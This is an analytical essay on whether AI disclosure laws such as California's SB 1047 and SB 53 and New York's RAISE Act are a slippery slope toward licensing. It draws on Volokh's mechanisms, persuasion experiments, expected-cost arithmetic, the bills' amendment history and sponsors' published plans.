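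A good slippery-slope argument has to explain why legislators' votes would change after the first law passes. Suppose 30% of legislators want no AI law, 40% want disclosure and nothing more, and 30% want licensing. (Volokh uses the same split for a dispute about street cameras.) The middle group can join the licensing group to pass a disclosure law, then join the group that wants no law to defeat licensing. As long as everyone's preferences stay fixed, the middle group can vote for disclosure without risking licensing. An argument that doesn't explain what would change this can still persuade people. LaFollette (2005) complains in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that slippery-slope arguments sound suggestive even when the details are vague or absent.

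### How one law can make another more likely

The clearest of Volokh's mechanisms is lower costs, which works without anyone changing their mind about what is right. In his camera example, 20% of voters oppose police cameras on principle, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. In each group that wants cameras, 30% think the equipment costs too much. A proposal for cameras alone therefore gets 56% of the vote, while one that included face recognition would have got 42%. Once the city has bought the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60%. The voters who wanted cameras without face recognition have helped to bring about the result they liked least.

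Volokh suggests asking whether a law would give the government information, tools, experience or legal power that would make a later step easier or less expensive. A disclosure law would most plausibly supply information and experience. The state would learn who the large developers were and how they assessed danger, and its staff would get used to reading incident reports. This would matter only if some legislators already favoured licensing in principle but were holding back because it looked expensive or difficult to run. Even then, a disclosure law might not help them much. The hard part of licensing is deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release, and an office that collects documents may learn little about how to do that. If the office can't make sense of the documents, voters might become more sceptical of giving it a larger job.

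A related mechanism starts with a law that people flout. Some voters would prefer no rule, but once one exists, they would rather see it harshly enforced than ignored. A disclosure law could lead to licensing this way if developers openly broke their own published safety frameworks and enough legislators concluded that only prior approval would restrain them. Larger fines would be the more obvious response, so an opponent of the law would have to explain why legislators would choose licensing instead.

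**Changed attitudes.** People often treat the law as evidence of what is reasonable. Volokh cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when interviewers told respondents that Congress had enacted them. He expects this effect to be strongest where voters hold weak opinions, think pragmatically, trust the lawmakers and find the subject complicated. AI regulation is complicated, and many voters probably have no settled view of it.

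But the argument depends on what voters infer from a disclosure law. They might conclude that catastrophic risk from AI is real, which would help the case for licensing, or they could equally conclude that legislators studied the risk and thought reports were enough. The slope works only if the first conclusion is more common and also leads voters to think that developers shouldn't decide for themselves when to release a model.

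Voters can also draw the wrong lesson from a law's results. Volokh warns that a law's backers may credit it with improvements that had other causes, then use the supposed success to argue for going further. Catastrophes are a particularly poor measure of success, because a decade without one would be consistent with either a disclosure law that worked or a useless law and a risk that was already low. Volokh suggests that people who fear the later step negotiate a sound method of evaluating the law while they still have some leverage over the original bill.

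**Tolerance of small changes.** Legislators and reporters have limited time, so they may let through a series of minor changes when they would have fought a single large one. People also don't want to look like extremists for opposing a trivial amendment. For example, disclosure could conceivably lead to licensing through optional audits, then compulsory audits of compliance, then audits of whether the model is safe, and finally a ban on selling the model without a favourable audit.

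This mechanism works only if each of those changes looks minor to the people who might oppose it. The last one takes away the developer's power to decide on release, so it would be hard to present as a technical adjustment. AI companies also seem unlikely to overlook the earlier ones, after more than a hundred startups signed letters against SB 1047. Volokh himself notes that on a heated subject, several small proposals may attract more opposition in total than one big one.

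**Shifts in political power.** A law may leave everyone's opinions alone and change how many people hold each opinion. Volokh imagines an electorate split evenly between gun owners, 80% of whom oppose a handgun ban, and non-owners, 25% of whom oppose it. The ban loses, with 52.5% against. If a costly training requirement then reduces gun owners to 40% of the electorate, opposition falls to

(0.40 × 80%) + (0.60 × 25%) = 47%,

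and the ban passes although neither group has changed its views.

A new agency can have a similar effect, because its staff have a reason to want a larger programme. For a disclosure law to lead to licensing in this way, it would have to create a group that benefits from licensing in particular, or weaken the companies that resist it. A handful of staff who process filings is a small constituency compared with the AI industry. The law could also make its opponents more determined, since people who feel under attack often organise.

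**Political momentum.** Legislators rarely know exactly how strong a movement is, so they look at whether it has been winning. When the US House passed the Brady Bill on handgun sales in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said that "the stranglehold of the NRA [National Rifle Association] on Congress is now broken". If other members believed him, they had less reason to fear voting for the next gun control bill, even if the NRA was as strong as before. Activists and donors may also put more effort into a cause that has started to win.

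A disclosure law would create momentum for licensing only if legislators saw it as a victory for the people who wanted licensing. They might see it as a defeat for them if the companies had first won large concessions, or if some companies supported the final bill. Volokh thinks a bargain in which each side gains something is less likely to create momentum, because neither side looks like the clear winner. Winning can also make a movement complacent. According to a history he cites, donations to anti-alcohol groups fell dramatically after Prohibition became law.

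An opponent who relies on several of these mechanisms should say which ones apply. Volokh lists six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible: a register shows the police where the guns are, and it may give them legal grounds to search the owners' homes.

A legal barrier to the later step can make the earlier one safer to accept. *Slippery Slope June*, The Volokh Conspiracy's republication of Volokh's article in instalments, added that the Supreme Court had since held gun confiscation unconstitutional in *D.C. v. Heller* (2008), though the vote was 5–4 and a later court could overrule it. A disclosure law could include a clause ruling out licensing, but the clause would be much weaker than a constitutional right because the next legislature could repeal it. Volokh thinks such promises might still have some moral or political influence.

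### Experiments on individuals

The foot-in-the-door argument shares its name with a finding in psychology. *Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) describes two experiments in California that tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more willing to agree to a large one.

In one experiment, a caller telephoned women at home and asked a few questions about their household soaps. Three days later he called again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house, going through the cupboards and listing the products. Of the women who had answered the earlier questions, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of women who had received no earlier call.

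In the other experiment, researchers asked residents to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. When this was the first request, 16.7% agreed. Among people who had agreed about two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% did. Nearly half agreed even when the earlier request had been to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who comply once begin to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things.

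Later experiments found weaker effects. Beaman and colleagues (1983) and Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) each pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, and both found that the effect was small on average.

Even a large effect would be weak evidence about legislation. In the experiments, the same person answered both requests within a couple of weeks, didn't know a second request was coming, and heard nobody argue for the other side. A legislature may take years to reach the second question, and by then many of its members may be new. Lobbyists will have given them their own predictions of what comes next. Committees, the second chamber and the governor can each stop the bill. An individual legislator might come to see herself as someone who regulates AI, but that would affect one vote at most.

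The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford proposed that people judge a slippery-slope argument partly by how probable the feared outcome is and how bad it would be. In later experiments, reported in *The Psychological Mechanism of the Slippery Slope Argument* (2011), Corner, Hahn and Oaksford found that how probable the outcome seems depends on how people draw the boundaries of categories. Accepting one case as a member of a category makes people more willing to include similar cases, so the argument seems stronger when the first step resembles the feared one.

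This gives the argument some rational basis, because people do extend categories to similar cases. It also suggests why New York's licence-like disclosure statement helps opponents. Its resemblance to a licence might make it easier for a later legislature to add conditions to the filing, but it isn't evidence that a majority would want to.

### Putting the argument into numbers

Volokh's question about whether to support a bill breaks down into how good the bill is, how bad the later step would be, and how likely the bill is to lead others to take that step. These can go into a single comparison. Let p₁ be the chance of licensing within, say, ten years if the bill passes, p₀ the chance if it fails, and H the harm that licensing would do. Then

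expected cost of the slope = (p₁ − p₀) × H.

A person who dislikes licensing should oppose the bill if the expected harm from the added chance of licensing is greater than the bill's own net benefit, and support it otherwise. Licensing may be quite likely after the bill passes, but only the increase in likelihood caused by the bill counts against it.

The table shows three cases with invented numbers. In each, licensing does 100 units of harm, and the disclosure bill by itself has a net benefit of 5 units.

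| Invented case | Chance of licensing if the bill passes | Chance if it fails | Expected cost of the slope | Bill's benefit minus that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill opens the way | 30% | 10% | 20 | −15 |
| Licensing was likely anyway | 62% | 60% | 2 | 3 |
| The bill relieves the pressure | 10% | 25% | −15 | 20 |

Suppose a bill is worth having for its own sake but opens the way to licensing, which would be far worse, by making it 20 percentage points more likely. The slippery-slope argument against the bill then succeeds. A supporter could correctly reply that licensing still probably won't happen, but the added risk would outweigh the bill's benefits.

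Licensing is much more likely in the second case than in the first, but the slippery-slope argument fails. The public may have become so alarmed about AI that a majority would vote for licensing whether or not the disclosure bill passed. Blocking the bill would give up 5 units of benefit to avoid an expected loss of 2.

In the third case, passing a modest bill makes licensing less likely. Suppose voters want the government to do something about AI, and a weak law satisfies enough of them to keep licensing off the agenda. Someone who dislikes licensing then has an extra reason to vote for the bill. Volokh allows for this possibility when he notes that refusing a modest measure can provoke a backlash and bring about the outcome its opponents fear. Evidence on whether weak policies have actually displaced stronger ones has to come from other fields.

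With these numbers, the break-even point is an increase of 5 percentage points, because 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05. For someone who thinks licensing would do 1,000 units of harm, the break-even point is half a percentage point, so they should oppose the bill in the second case as well. This explains some of the disagreement between reasonable people over the same bill, because they may expect the same increase in the chance of licensing but differ about how bad it would be. In the third case, the bill makes licensing less likely, so a higher estimate of the harm strengthens the reason to pass it.

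The formula assumes that licensing would be equally harmful whether or not a disclosure law came first, but regulators who had read several years of incident reports might design a better system, or a more intrusive one. It also assumes that the only alternative to the bill is no bill, although legislators could often amend it instead. Someone who also fears shutdown powers would need to estimate separately how much the bill changes the probability of those.

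The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe both p₁ and p₀. The bill either passes or fails, and we can only guess what would have happened otherwise. Volokh says he wanted to include case studies of real slippery slopes but left them out because it is so hard to tell whether one law caused another.

He does give a suggestive pair of newspaper reports from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993, the vice chairwoman of the regional health commission said there was no "slippery slope" toward a total ban on smoking in public places, and that the commission was mainly worried about minors' access to machines. Seven years later, the commission banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. But opinion about smoking was changing well beyond Princeton, so the commission might have reached the same ban without the earlier measure. The case could fit either of the first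 two rows of the table.

### What the backers' aims can show

Suppose an opponent proves that a disclosure bill's backers want licensing. Wanting licensing makes the backers more likely to campaign for it, but they may campaign just as hard if the bill fails.

To see the effect, let w be the chance that the backers push for licensing, s₁ their chance of success if the disclosure bill has passed, and s₀ their chance of success if it has failed. If nobody else is pushing for licensing, and the backers are equally likely to push either way, then

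p₁ − p₀ = w × (s₁ − s₀).

Using invented numbers again, suppose the opponent at first thinks there is a 20% chance that the backers will push for licensing (w), and a 10% chance that they will succeed if they do. The chance of licensing is then 2%. Proof of the backers' aims raises w to 100%, and the chance of licensing to 10%. This fivefold increase is a good reason to watch the backers closely. But if the disclosure law does nothing to help them succeed, the chance of licensing is 10% whether the law passes or fails.

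Suppose one of Volokh's mechanisms is at work, and passing the bill raises its backers' chance of winning licensing, if they push for it, from 10% to 15%. If they are certain to push, the bill adds 5 percentage points to the chance of licensing. If there is only a 20% chance that they will push, it adds 1 point. The backers' aims therefore affect how much the bill raises the chance of licensing, but only if such a mechanism exists.

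Aims can also be indirect evidence that a mechanism exists. An experienced advocacy group probably knows more than most voters about what it will propose next and who might vote for it. If such a group spends its limited money on a modest bill, it may have judged that the bill will help it later. But it may have had a more innocent reason, which an opponent needs some grounds to rule out.

Backers' statements can help decide between these explanations, especially if they explain how the bill would lead to further steps. Volokh quotes two supporters of strict gun control. Pete Shields, who founded the group that became Handgun Control, Inc., said in 1976 that his movement would have to take "one step at a time", first slowing handgun sales, then requiring registration, and then making nearly all private possession illegal. He did not explain why one step would lead to the next. The columnist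 Charles Krauthammer wrote in 1996 that the real purpose of banning assault weapons was to "desensitize the public" before confiscation. His statement is better evidence of a slope because he named the mechanism. But this was only his opinion about how the public would react, and Congress let the federal ban lapse in 2004 without moving on to confiscation.

Volokh defends a rule of thumb he calls the ad hominem heuristic, under which voters presume against even a minor proposal if its backers also want something the voters strongly oppose. Most voters have no time to work out which slippery-slope mechanisms apply, and knowing who supports a bill is a quick substitute. He says strong evidence that the bill is good or that the slope is unlikely can rebut the presumption. He also admits that the heuristic encourages people to attack each other's motives and can defeat useful measures that most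 people would have accepted on their merits. Limited time is a weaker justification for legislators and professional lobbyists, who have staff to read the bill and check whether it would make licensing easier to enact.

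## Did the bills themselves contain a route to licensing?

A bill can open the way to stricter rules by delegating power to an agency, which might then lower a threshold or issue binding standards for developers without a vote in the legislature. A bill can also tell officials to study the subject and send recommendations to the legislature. This only invites legislation, because nothing changes until a majority votes for it. In Volokh's example, the 40% of legislators who want disclosure and nothing more can still defeat licensing after such an invitation, but they may not get the chance if the bill delegated the decision to an agency.

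Whether SB 1047 contained a route to licensing depends heavily on which version of the bill one reads. Legislators amended it eight times between March 20 and July 3, 2024, and again in August, so its critics and supporters were often describing different texts.

### SB 1047 as introduced

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), dated February 7, 2024, already provided for the Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. If it could, it had to send the Division a certification, under penalty of perjury, giving its reasons. Otherwise, it could still train the model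 unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and "implement all covered guidance".

The clause about guidance delegated broad authority over what developers had to do. *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, described it as a duty to follow guidance from the new Division. The definition was broader and also covered guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the practices of other developers, and any safety standards "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector". A developer's legal duties could therefore have grown because a standards body published a document or because expert opinion changed.

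A second clause came closer to licensing. The developer's protocol had to meet any "other criteria" that the Division stated in guidance for keeping a hazardous model safe, and it had to say that nobody could train, operate or possess the model without complying with the protocol. If the Division had added a criterion that an outside reviewer must approve training before it starts, the developer would have had to include that requirement in its protocol and follow it, without legislators ever voting on it. A court might well have held that the Division had exceeded its authority, since the bill did not mention approval, although the bill also required courts to construe it liberally. This clause was the best textual evidence the opponents had, and they could have relied on it more.

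Under the February text, the Division could review certifications, publish summaries, advise the Attorney General and accredit outside bodies that developers could choose to use. It could not itself approve, refuse or halt anything. A developer that tested a finished model and found it safe had until 30 days after release to certify this to the Division, so it could release the model first.

The Division could charge developers fees, but only enough to cover its reasonable costs, and it could not spend the money until the legislature appropriated it. The Division therefore lacked the financial incentive that Chilson had criticised in the Center for AI Policy's agency.

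On shutdown powers, the February text had three relevant provisions.

- The developer, and any company renting out a large enough computing cluster, had to be able to carry out a full shutdown. AEI called the developer's duty "a killswitch". The definition covered all copies and derivatives in the custody of "a person", without saying which person, and this alarmed open-source developers, who cannot switch off copies that strangers have downloaded.
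- The Attorney General could ask a court to have a model deleted, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The court could also order a full shutdown, and the bill put that remedy in a separate paragraph without the same condition. Fines of up to 10% of a model's development cost did not depend on harm either. The state could therefore have acted against a developer that had hurt nobody, though it had to persuade a judge first.
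- The Division had to describe the kinds of AI incident likely to amount to a state of emergency and the steps the Governor could then order. It also had to appoint a committee to advise the Governor on when to declare one. California's governor already had emergency powers, and the bill did not extend them. But officials who have a written plan for using a power may be quicker to use it, so this clause deserves more attention than it received.

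### The amendments of June 2024

By April 16, the amended text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had made the positive safety determination an optional "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim it or accept the full set of duties.

The exemption still drew one of the more serious accusations against the bill, that it amounted to a ban. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a developer could not know whether a model was safe without training it, but could not train it without first judging whether it was safe. The Chamber said this "perpetual catch-22" stopped developers from training frontier models altogether. It was wrong about that, because a developer that could not claim the exemption could still train the model after meeting additional duties. But the Chamber was right that the clause required a judgement about a model that did not yet exist,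 and the Assembly's privacy committee removed the clause in June.

The committee's analysis for its June 18 hearing, published by the California Legislature, describes that round of changes, which went into the bill's June 20 text. The changes moved the bill closer to licensing in some ways and further from it in others.

Several of the committee's amendments reduced what officials could demand. Developers now only had to "consider" guidance from the Division, NIST and other reputable bodies. The committee removed the clause that let the Division add criteria to a developer's protocol, and the instruction not to start training a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A full shutdown no longer covered modified copies outside the developer's control. The committee also moved the Division into the Government Operations Agency and placed it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, which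 had to include one member from industry and one from the open-source community.

Other changes gave officials more power. The February text had fixed the computing threshold in the statute, though it also covered models of similar performance. Under the amended bill, the Division would reset the threshold by regulation every year from January 1, 2027. The committee acknowledged that its changes let the Division decide which companies the bill covered and "how strictly to enforce compliance", and it created the board for that reason.

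The power to change the computing threshold was less dangerous than it sounds, because the Division could not change the $100 million minimum cost. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^25, would have covered no additional models, because those between the two thresholds would cost only $10 million to $100 million. If computing then became cheaper, even some models above 10^26 would fall below the cost minimum. A lower threshold would have added models only if computing cost more than we assumed. For example, at twice the price, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have added models costing between $100 million and $200 million.

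Chau's warning that the bill would reach ever more firms was best supported by its rules on fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model further training. A company that did enough fine-tuning on a covered model counted as a developer with duties of its own. The initial threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, but from 2027 the Division could set a new one, and no minimum cost applied. The committee thought the initial threshold might prove far too high. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, which it put at roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process). A leaked estimate for the training of GPT-4 was 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. If the Division had taken this evidence seriously, it could have lowered the threshold a long way and brought in much smaller companies without a vote.

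The June text also came closer to a licence than any other version. Until then, accreditation for outside auditors had been optional. From January 1, 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division before using a covered model commercially or making it available to the public.

The committee said in the same analysis that the bill did "not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". That was correct if licensing means that a public authority approves each model, since a private auditor would have issued the certificate. But an opponent could reasonably have called the June 20 text licensing by proxy, because the developer would have had to wait for somebody else's permission and the state would have decided who could give it. The auditor might also have had to judge whether the model was safe, since the certificate would have covered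 the developer's duties under the bill, including the duty not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 draft also relied on private auditors before deployment, but added a federal permit.

The committee also tightened the release rule. The earlier text directed developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee worried that this might only oblige them to try, so it replaced the word with a plain prohibition.

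### Could the Division have blocked research?

In early July, Chilson claimed that the Division would set the threshold and could restrict or block research proposals. The current version of the bill at the time was from either June 20 or July 3, depending on exactly when he wrote.

He was right about the threshold, at least for computing power from 2027. Neither text supports the rest of his statement. Developers did not have to submit research proposals. They had to give the Division a copy of their safety protocol, but they could start training without waiting for a reply, and the Division could not reject the protocol or add conditions to it. From 2028, under the June text, an auditor could have stopped a developer from selling or publishing a model by withholding a certificate, but could not have stopped the developer from doing research on it.

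The February text comes somewhat closer to Chilson's description, because the Division's criteria could have become conditions for training. But those conditions would have applied to every developer in the same position, and the Division could not have used them to reject one company's project. None of the February, June, July or August versions contains the power to block research that Chilson described.

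### What July and August removed

The California Legislature's text of July 3 replaced the certificate, which had been in the bill for 13 days, with a yearly compliance audit starting in 2028. The auditor had to list any breaches and recommend improvements, but a bad report no longer kept a model off the market. The Division also lost its power to accredit auditors and could only issue guidance on how to conduct an audit.

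The July text narrowed the court's powers too. A judge could order a shutdown, a deletion or a change to the model only if the model had caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In February, that condition had applied to deletion but not to shutdown.

The July text kept the Division, its fees, its power over the thresholds and the penalty of perjury. It also gave the Division a less obvious way to influence the law by requiring it to propose model jury instructions to the Judicial Council, which could adopt or reject them. In drafting the instructions, the Division had to consider how to incorporate its own regulations. Developers might have had reason to follow those regulations closely if they expected a jury to hear about them.

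The largest retreat came in the amendments of August 15. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the bill's co-sponsor, listed the changes in an overview, and Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) describes the main ones the same way. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, and the official summary of the final bill no longer mentions fees or a fund for them. Developers would now send statements of compliance to the Attorney General, no longer under penalty of perjury.

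Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amended bill let the state seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, so a developer that skipped a step without hurting anyone would usually have owed nothing. The amendments also removed shutdown and deletion from the bill's named remedies. That change may have been partly cosmetic, because a court could still grant an injunction to prevent irreparable injury, and Calvin describes the bar for one as "high but reachable".

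The required standard changed from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care". Rinehart's point that judges could make reasonable care more demanding over time still applied. But this risk was familiar, because California law already made people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier version of the bill.

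The August amendments left some delegated power in place. Calvin names three of the Division's functions that moved to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and making rules for auditors. The rules for auditors, previously only guidance, became binding. The audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than in the July text.

However, the bill that the California Legislature passed on August 29 put new limits on the agency. The Board of Frontier Models had to approve any change to the thresholds before it took effect. A company that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model could not count as a developer, and no agency could change that figure except to adjust it for inflation. This closed the route by which the Division might have brought small companies under the bill. The duty to shut down a model now applied only to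 models and copies under the developer's control.

| Provision of SB 1047 | February 7 | June 20 | July 3 | Final text, August 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Fixed in the bill, plus models of similar performance | Division resets it yearly from 2027 | Division resets it yearly from 2027 | Agency resets it yearly from 2027, with the board's approval |
| Minimum cost for fine-tuned models | None | None | None | $10 million |
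| Official guidance | Developer must implement it | Developer must consider it | Developer must consider it | Agency issues it; developer must take reasonable care |
| Outside check before release | None | Auditor's certificate, from 2028 | None; yearly audit from 2028 | None; yearly audit from 2026 |
| Perjury | Yes | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Court-ordered deletion | After harm or imminent risk | After harm or imminent risk | After harm or imminent risk | No longer named |

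From February 7 to July 3, 2024, the text of SB 1047 gave real support to the accusation that it led toward licensing, but after that it gave very little. The support came from the duty to implement guidance until June 20, and then from the auditor's certificate. The milder accusation, that officials could extend the bill's reach without a vote, remained true until the veto, but from August it applied only to companies spending at least $10 million on fine-tuning or $100 million on training. Under the final text, even an aggressive agency would have needed another statute to make anyone wait for approval.

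### SB 53

After the veto, Governor Newsom convened a working group on frontier models to design a policy framework (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Opponents had much less to object to in SB 53, which created no new regulator and required developers to follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves.

An earlier version of the bill had two provisions of the kind opponents worried about. It would have required large developers to undergo independent audits starting in 2030, and it would have allowed the Attorney General to update the definitions that decided which companies the bill covered.

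The audit clause would have added a duty in 2030 without another vote, but legislators could read it in 2025 and decide whether they wanted it. The Attorney General's power was a true delegation, because nobody voting in 2025 could know how a later Attorney General would use it. Under the earlier text, if a company with $300 million in revenue trained one of the world's most capable models in 2028, the Attorney General might have extended the large developers' duties to it by regulation. Those duties would still have been to publish, report and undergo audits, so the power could have brought more companies under the law but would not have made any of them seek permission.

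Neither provision is in the law that Newsom signed in September 2025. In place of the Attorney General's power, the law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. In the example, the company with $300 million in revenue would stay outside the rules for large developers until legislators passed another bill.

An opponent could still object that a yearly report keeps the subject on the agenda and gives supporters of stricter rules a regular occasion to ask for them. Volokh's point about tolerance of small changes applies, since a modest adjustment to a definition might pass with little debate. But the department may also recommend a narrower law, and every change has to get through both chambers and past the governor. SB 53's text never supported the charge of licensing, though it did support the charge of delegated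 power until the last weeks before the bill passed in September 2025.

### The RAISE Act

The first version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had a similar ban. In both bills, this was the rule that most resembled a licence, because it set a standard for the model itself and not just for the developer's paperwork.

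A ban of this kind differs from a licence in who has to act when the risk is uncertain. Experts might disagree, for example, about how much a model would help a skilled person make a biological weapon. Under a licence, the developer would have to convince an official before releasing the model. Under the RAISE Act as passed, the developer made the first judgement and could release the model immediately, and the Attorney General would then have had to show in court that the risk was unreasonable.

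In practice the difference might have been smaller. "Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, and the act as passed carried penalties of up to $30 million, so a cautious company could have decided to ask the Attorney General's office for its opinion before every major release. If the office had routinely answered and companies had waited for its answers, New York would have had something like informal licensing without voting for it. The ban could plausibly have grown this way, but only if companies gave up the freedom the act left them to release models without asking. A large AI developer could lose far more than $30 million by releasing a major model months late, so many would probably have relied on their own lawyers.

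The ban would also have made it easier for a later legislature to introduce licensing. A licensing law needs a standard for refusing a model and an official with the authority to refuse it. The ban supplied a standard, so legislators would only have had to give an official that authority.

Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The 2026 amendments removed the ban, so the state now has less say over which models reach the public. They also introduced the disclosure statement, which makes the act look more like a licensing law but is only a form of registration.

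From June 2025 until the 2026 amendments, the text of the RAISE Act gave some support to the charge that such bills were a step toward licensing, because it contained a rule that officials could have enforced like a licensing requirement. Since the amendments, New York could introduce licensing only by passing a law that gives the office receiving the statements both a safety standard and the power to refuse.

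## Did advocates' published plans treat the bills as first steps?

None of the final bills let officials introduce licensing on their own, so anyone who wanted it would have had to go back to a legislature. Opponents said the bills' backers intended to do that. Their accusation combines three claims: that the backers planned a next step, that the step was licensing, and that they hid the plan. These claims don't have to be true together. A group might openly want licences, or quietly want nothing beyond audits.

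### What two sponsors asked for in 2023

Opponents' best evidence is *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, an open letter that Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wrote to eight members of Congress shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. In it, they declared their "firm support of a tiered federal licensing regime" similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, went on to co-sponsor SB 1047 and later, as Encode AI, SB 53.

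The regime would have covered general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Before deploying an advanced system, a developer would have had to show that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks. That test is broader than the one in the Center for AI Policy's draft, which was mainly about catastrophic danger. The groups wanted a new federal body to run the scheme and suggested the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as a model. This was an odd choice because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need that agency's approval before selling them.

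In the letter, one of SB 53's sponsors explicitly asked Congress for licensing about two years before the bill became law. This fills the gap that Techdirt's list left for SB 53.

The Center for AI Safety, another co-sponsor of SB 1047, also supported licensing in 2023. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable, the group submitted a response supporting a licensing system for frontier AI, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #12*. Under such a system, a company might have to protect its models against theft and improve its internal governance before training began. After training, it might have to demonstrate that the model was safe, much as drug companies must show the Food and Drug Administration that their drugs are safe.

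The limit of 10^23 operations that Techdirt attributed to the Center comes from the group's response to the NTIA. The response defined "powerful AI systems" as those that reached any of several thresholds, such as 10^23 operations in training, 80 billion parameters, or 70% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Critics called the proposal a ban on open models because they thought nobody could meet its requirements for such systems after releasing the weights.

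A common rule of thumb shows which models the limit would have caught. Training takes roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

operations. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on about 2 trillion tokens. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so it took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, more than eight times the limit. The smallest had 7 billion and took about 8.4 × 10^22, so it would just have escaped.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more charitable about proposals like this. Its author thinks most AI safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral" on open models, and that the few whose policies would rule them out treat this as collateral damage. This is a fair point about motive, but those policies would still stop developers from publishing open models.

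The newsletter also described an alternative to licensing, which it credited to the AI developer Anthropic. The government could rely on private auditors if it preferred not to license models itself, as the Securities and Exchange Commission relies on credit rating agencies. If auditing is a substitute for a government licence, it is harder to read every audit clause as a move toward one. But a substitute can have much the same effect as a licence, and the auditor's certificate that SB 1047 briefly required before a commercial release would have had that effect.

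In these documents, neither Encode nor the Center for AI Safety presented a state disclosure law as a step toward licensing. They asked federal officials for licensing directly, before SB 1047 existed. Those requests make it much more likely that these two sponsors of the bill would have pushed for licensing if they saw a chance, but they don't show whether a state disclosure law would have improved their chances. The third sponsor, the progressive group Economic Security Project Action, had different priorities. It wanted the benefits of AI to be widely shared, and its main contribution was CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers.

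### Disclosure as groundwork

Some researchers and supporters explained how modest rules might prepare the way for stronger ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the most detailed account. The paper had 24 authors, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to a note, not every author endorsed every claim.

The paper proposed three building blocks for regulation. Experts and officials would develop safety standards, developers would register and report so that regulators could see what they were doing, and the government would make developers comply with the standards. For compliance, it described voluntary certification, then a supervisory authority that could fine developers, then licences to deploy models and possibly to develop them.

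Anderljung and colleagues expected the weaker measures to help with the stronger ones. They wrote that voluntary schemes "often serve as the foundation for other regulatory approaches", and that regulators without information might regulate the wrong things. This is close to Volokh's mechanism of lower costs, in which an early law supplies the knowledge or tools that a later one needs. An opponent of the bills could have quoted the paper as evidence that this mechanism was more than theoretical.

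The paper also held that licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It warned that licensing the models of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the danger. By this reasoning, several years of reports showing that frontier models posed little risk would count against licensing, while reports of a series of dangerous models and near misses could support it. A disclosure law would therefore make the choice better informed, and whether it made licensing more likely would depend on what developers disclosed.

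The technology executive Emmett Shear asked for the specific chain of events by which SB 1047 would make the world safer. A supporter of the bill replied in *What is SB 1047 for?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write. The post said that the bill was not sufficient by itself, but was "a piece of the regulatory machine I'd ultimately want built", and that in the meantime it would mostly make existing voluntary safety processes more solid.

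After SB 53 and the RAISE Act had made progress, a LessWrong participant said that neither law would do much on its own, and that "starting small and working your way up is a classic political strategy". The participant asked whether the laws were symbolic gestures that helped to build a coalition, small improvements worth having for their own sake, or groundwork for something else.

*What is SB 1047 for?* replied that the laws established two things for government to regulate, frontier AI trained with large amounts of computing power and catastrophic risk. These definitions would prove useful later if outside auditors learned to judge whether a model was dangerous, whether it was deceptive and whether it was demonstrably safe. That would allow "more concrete regulation with more teeth".

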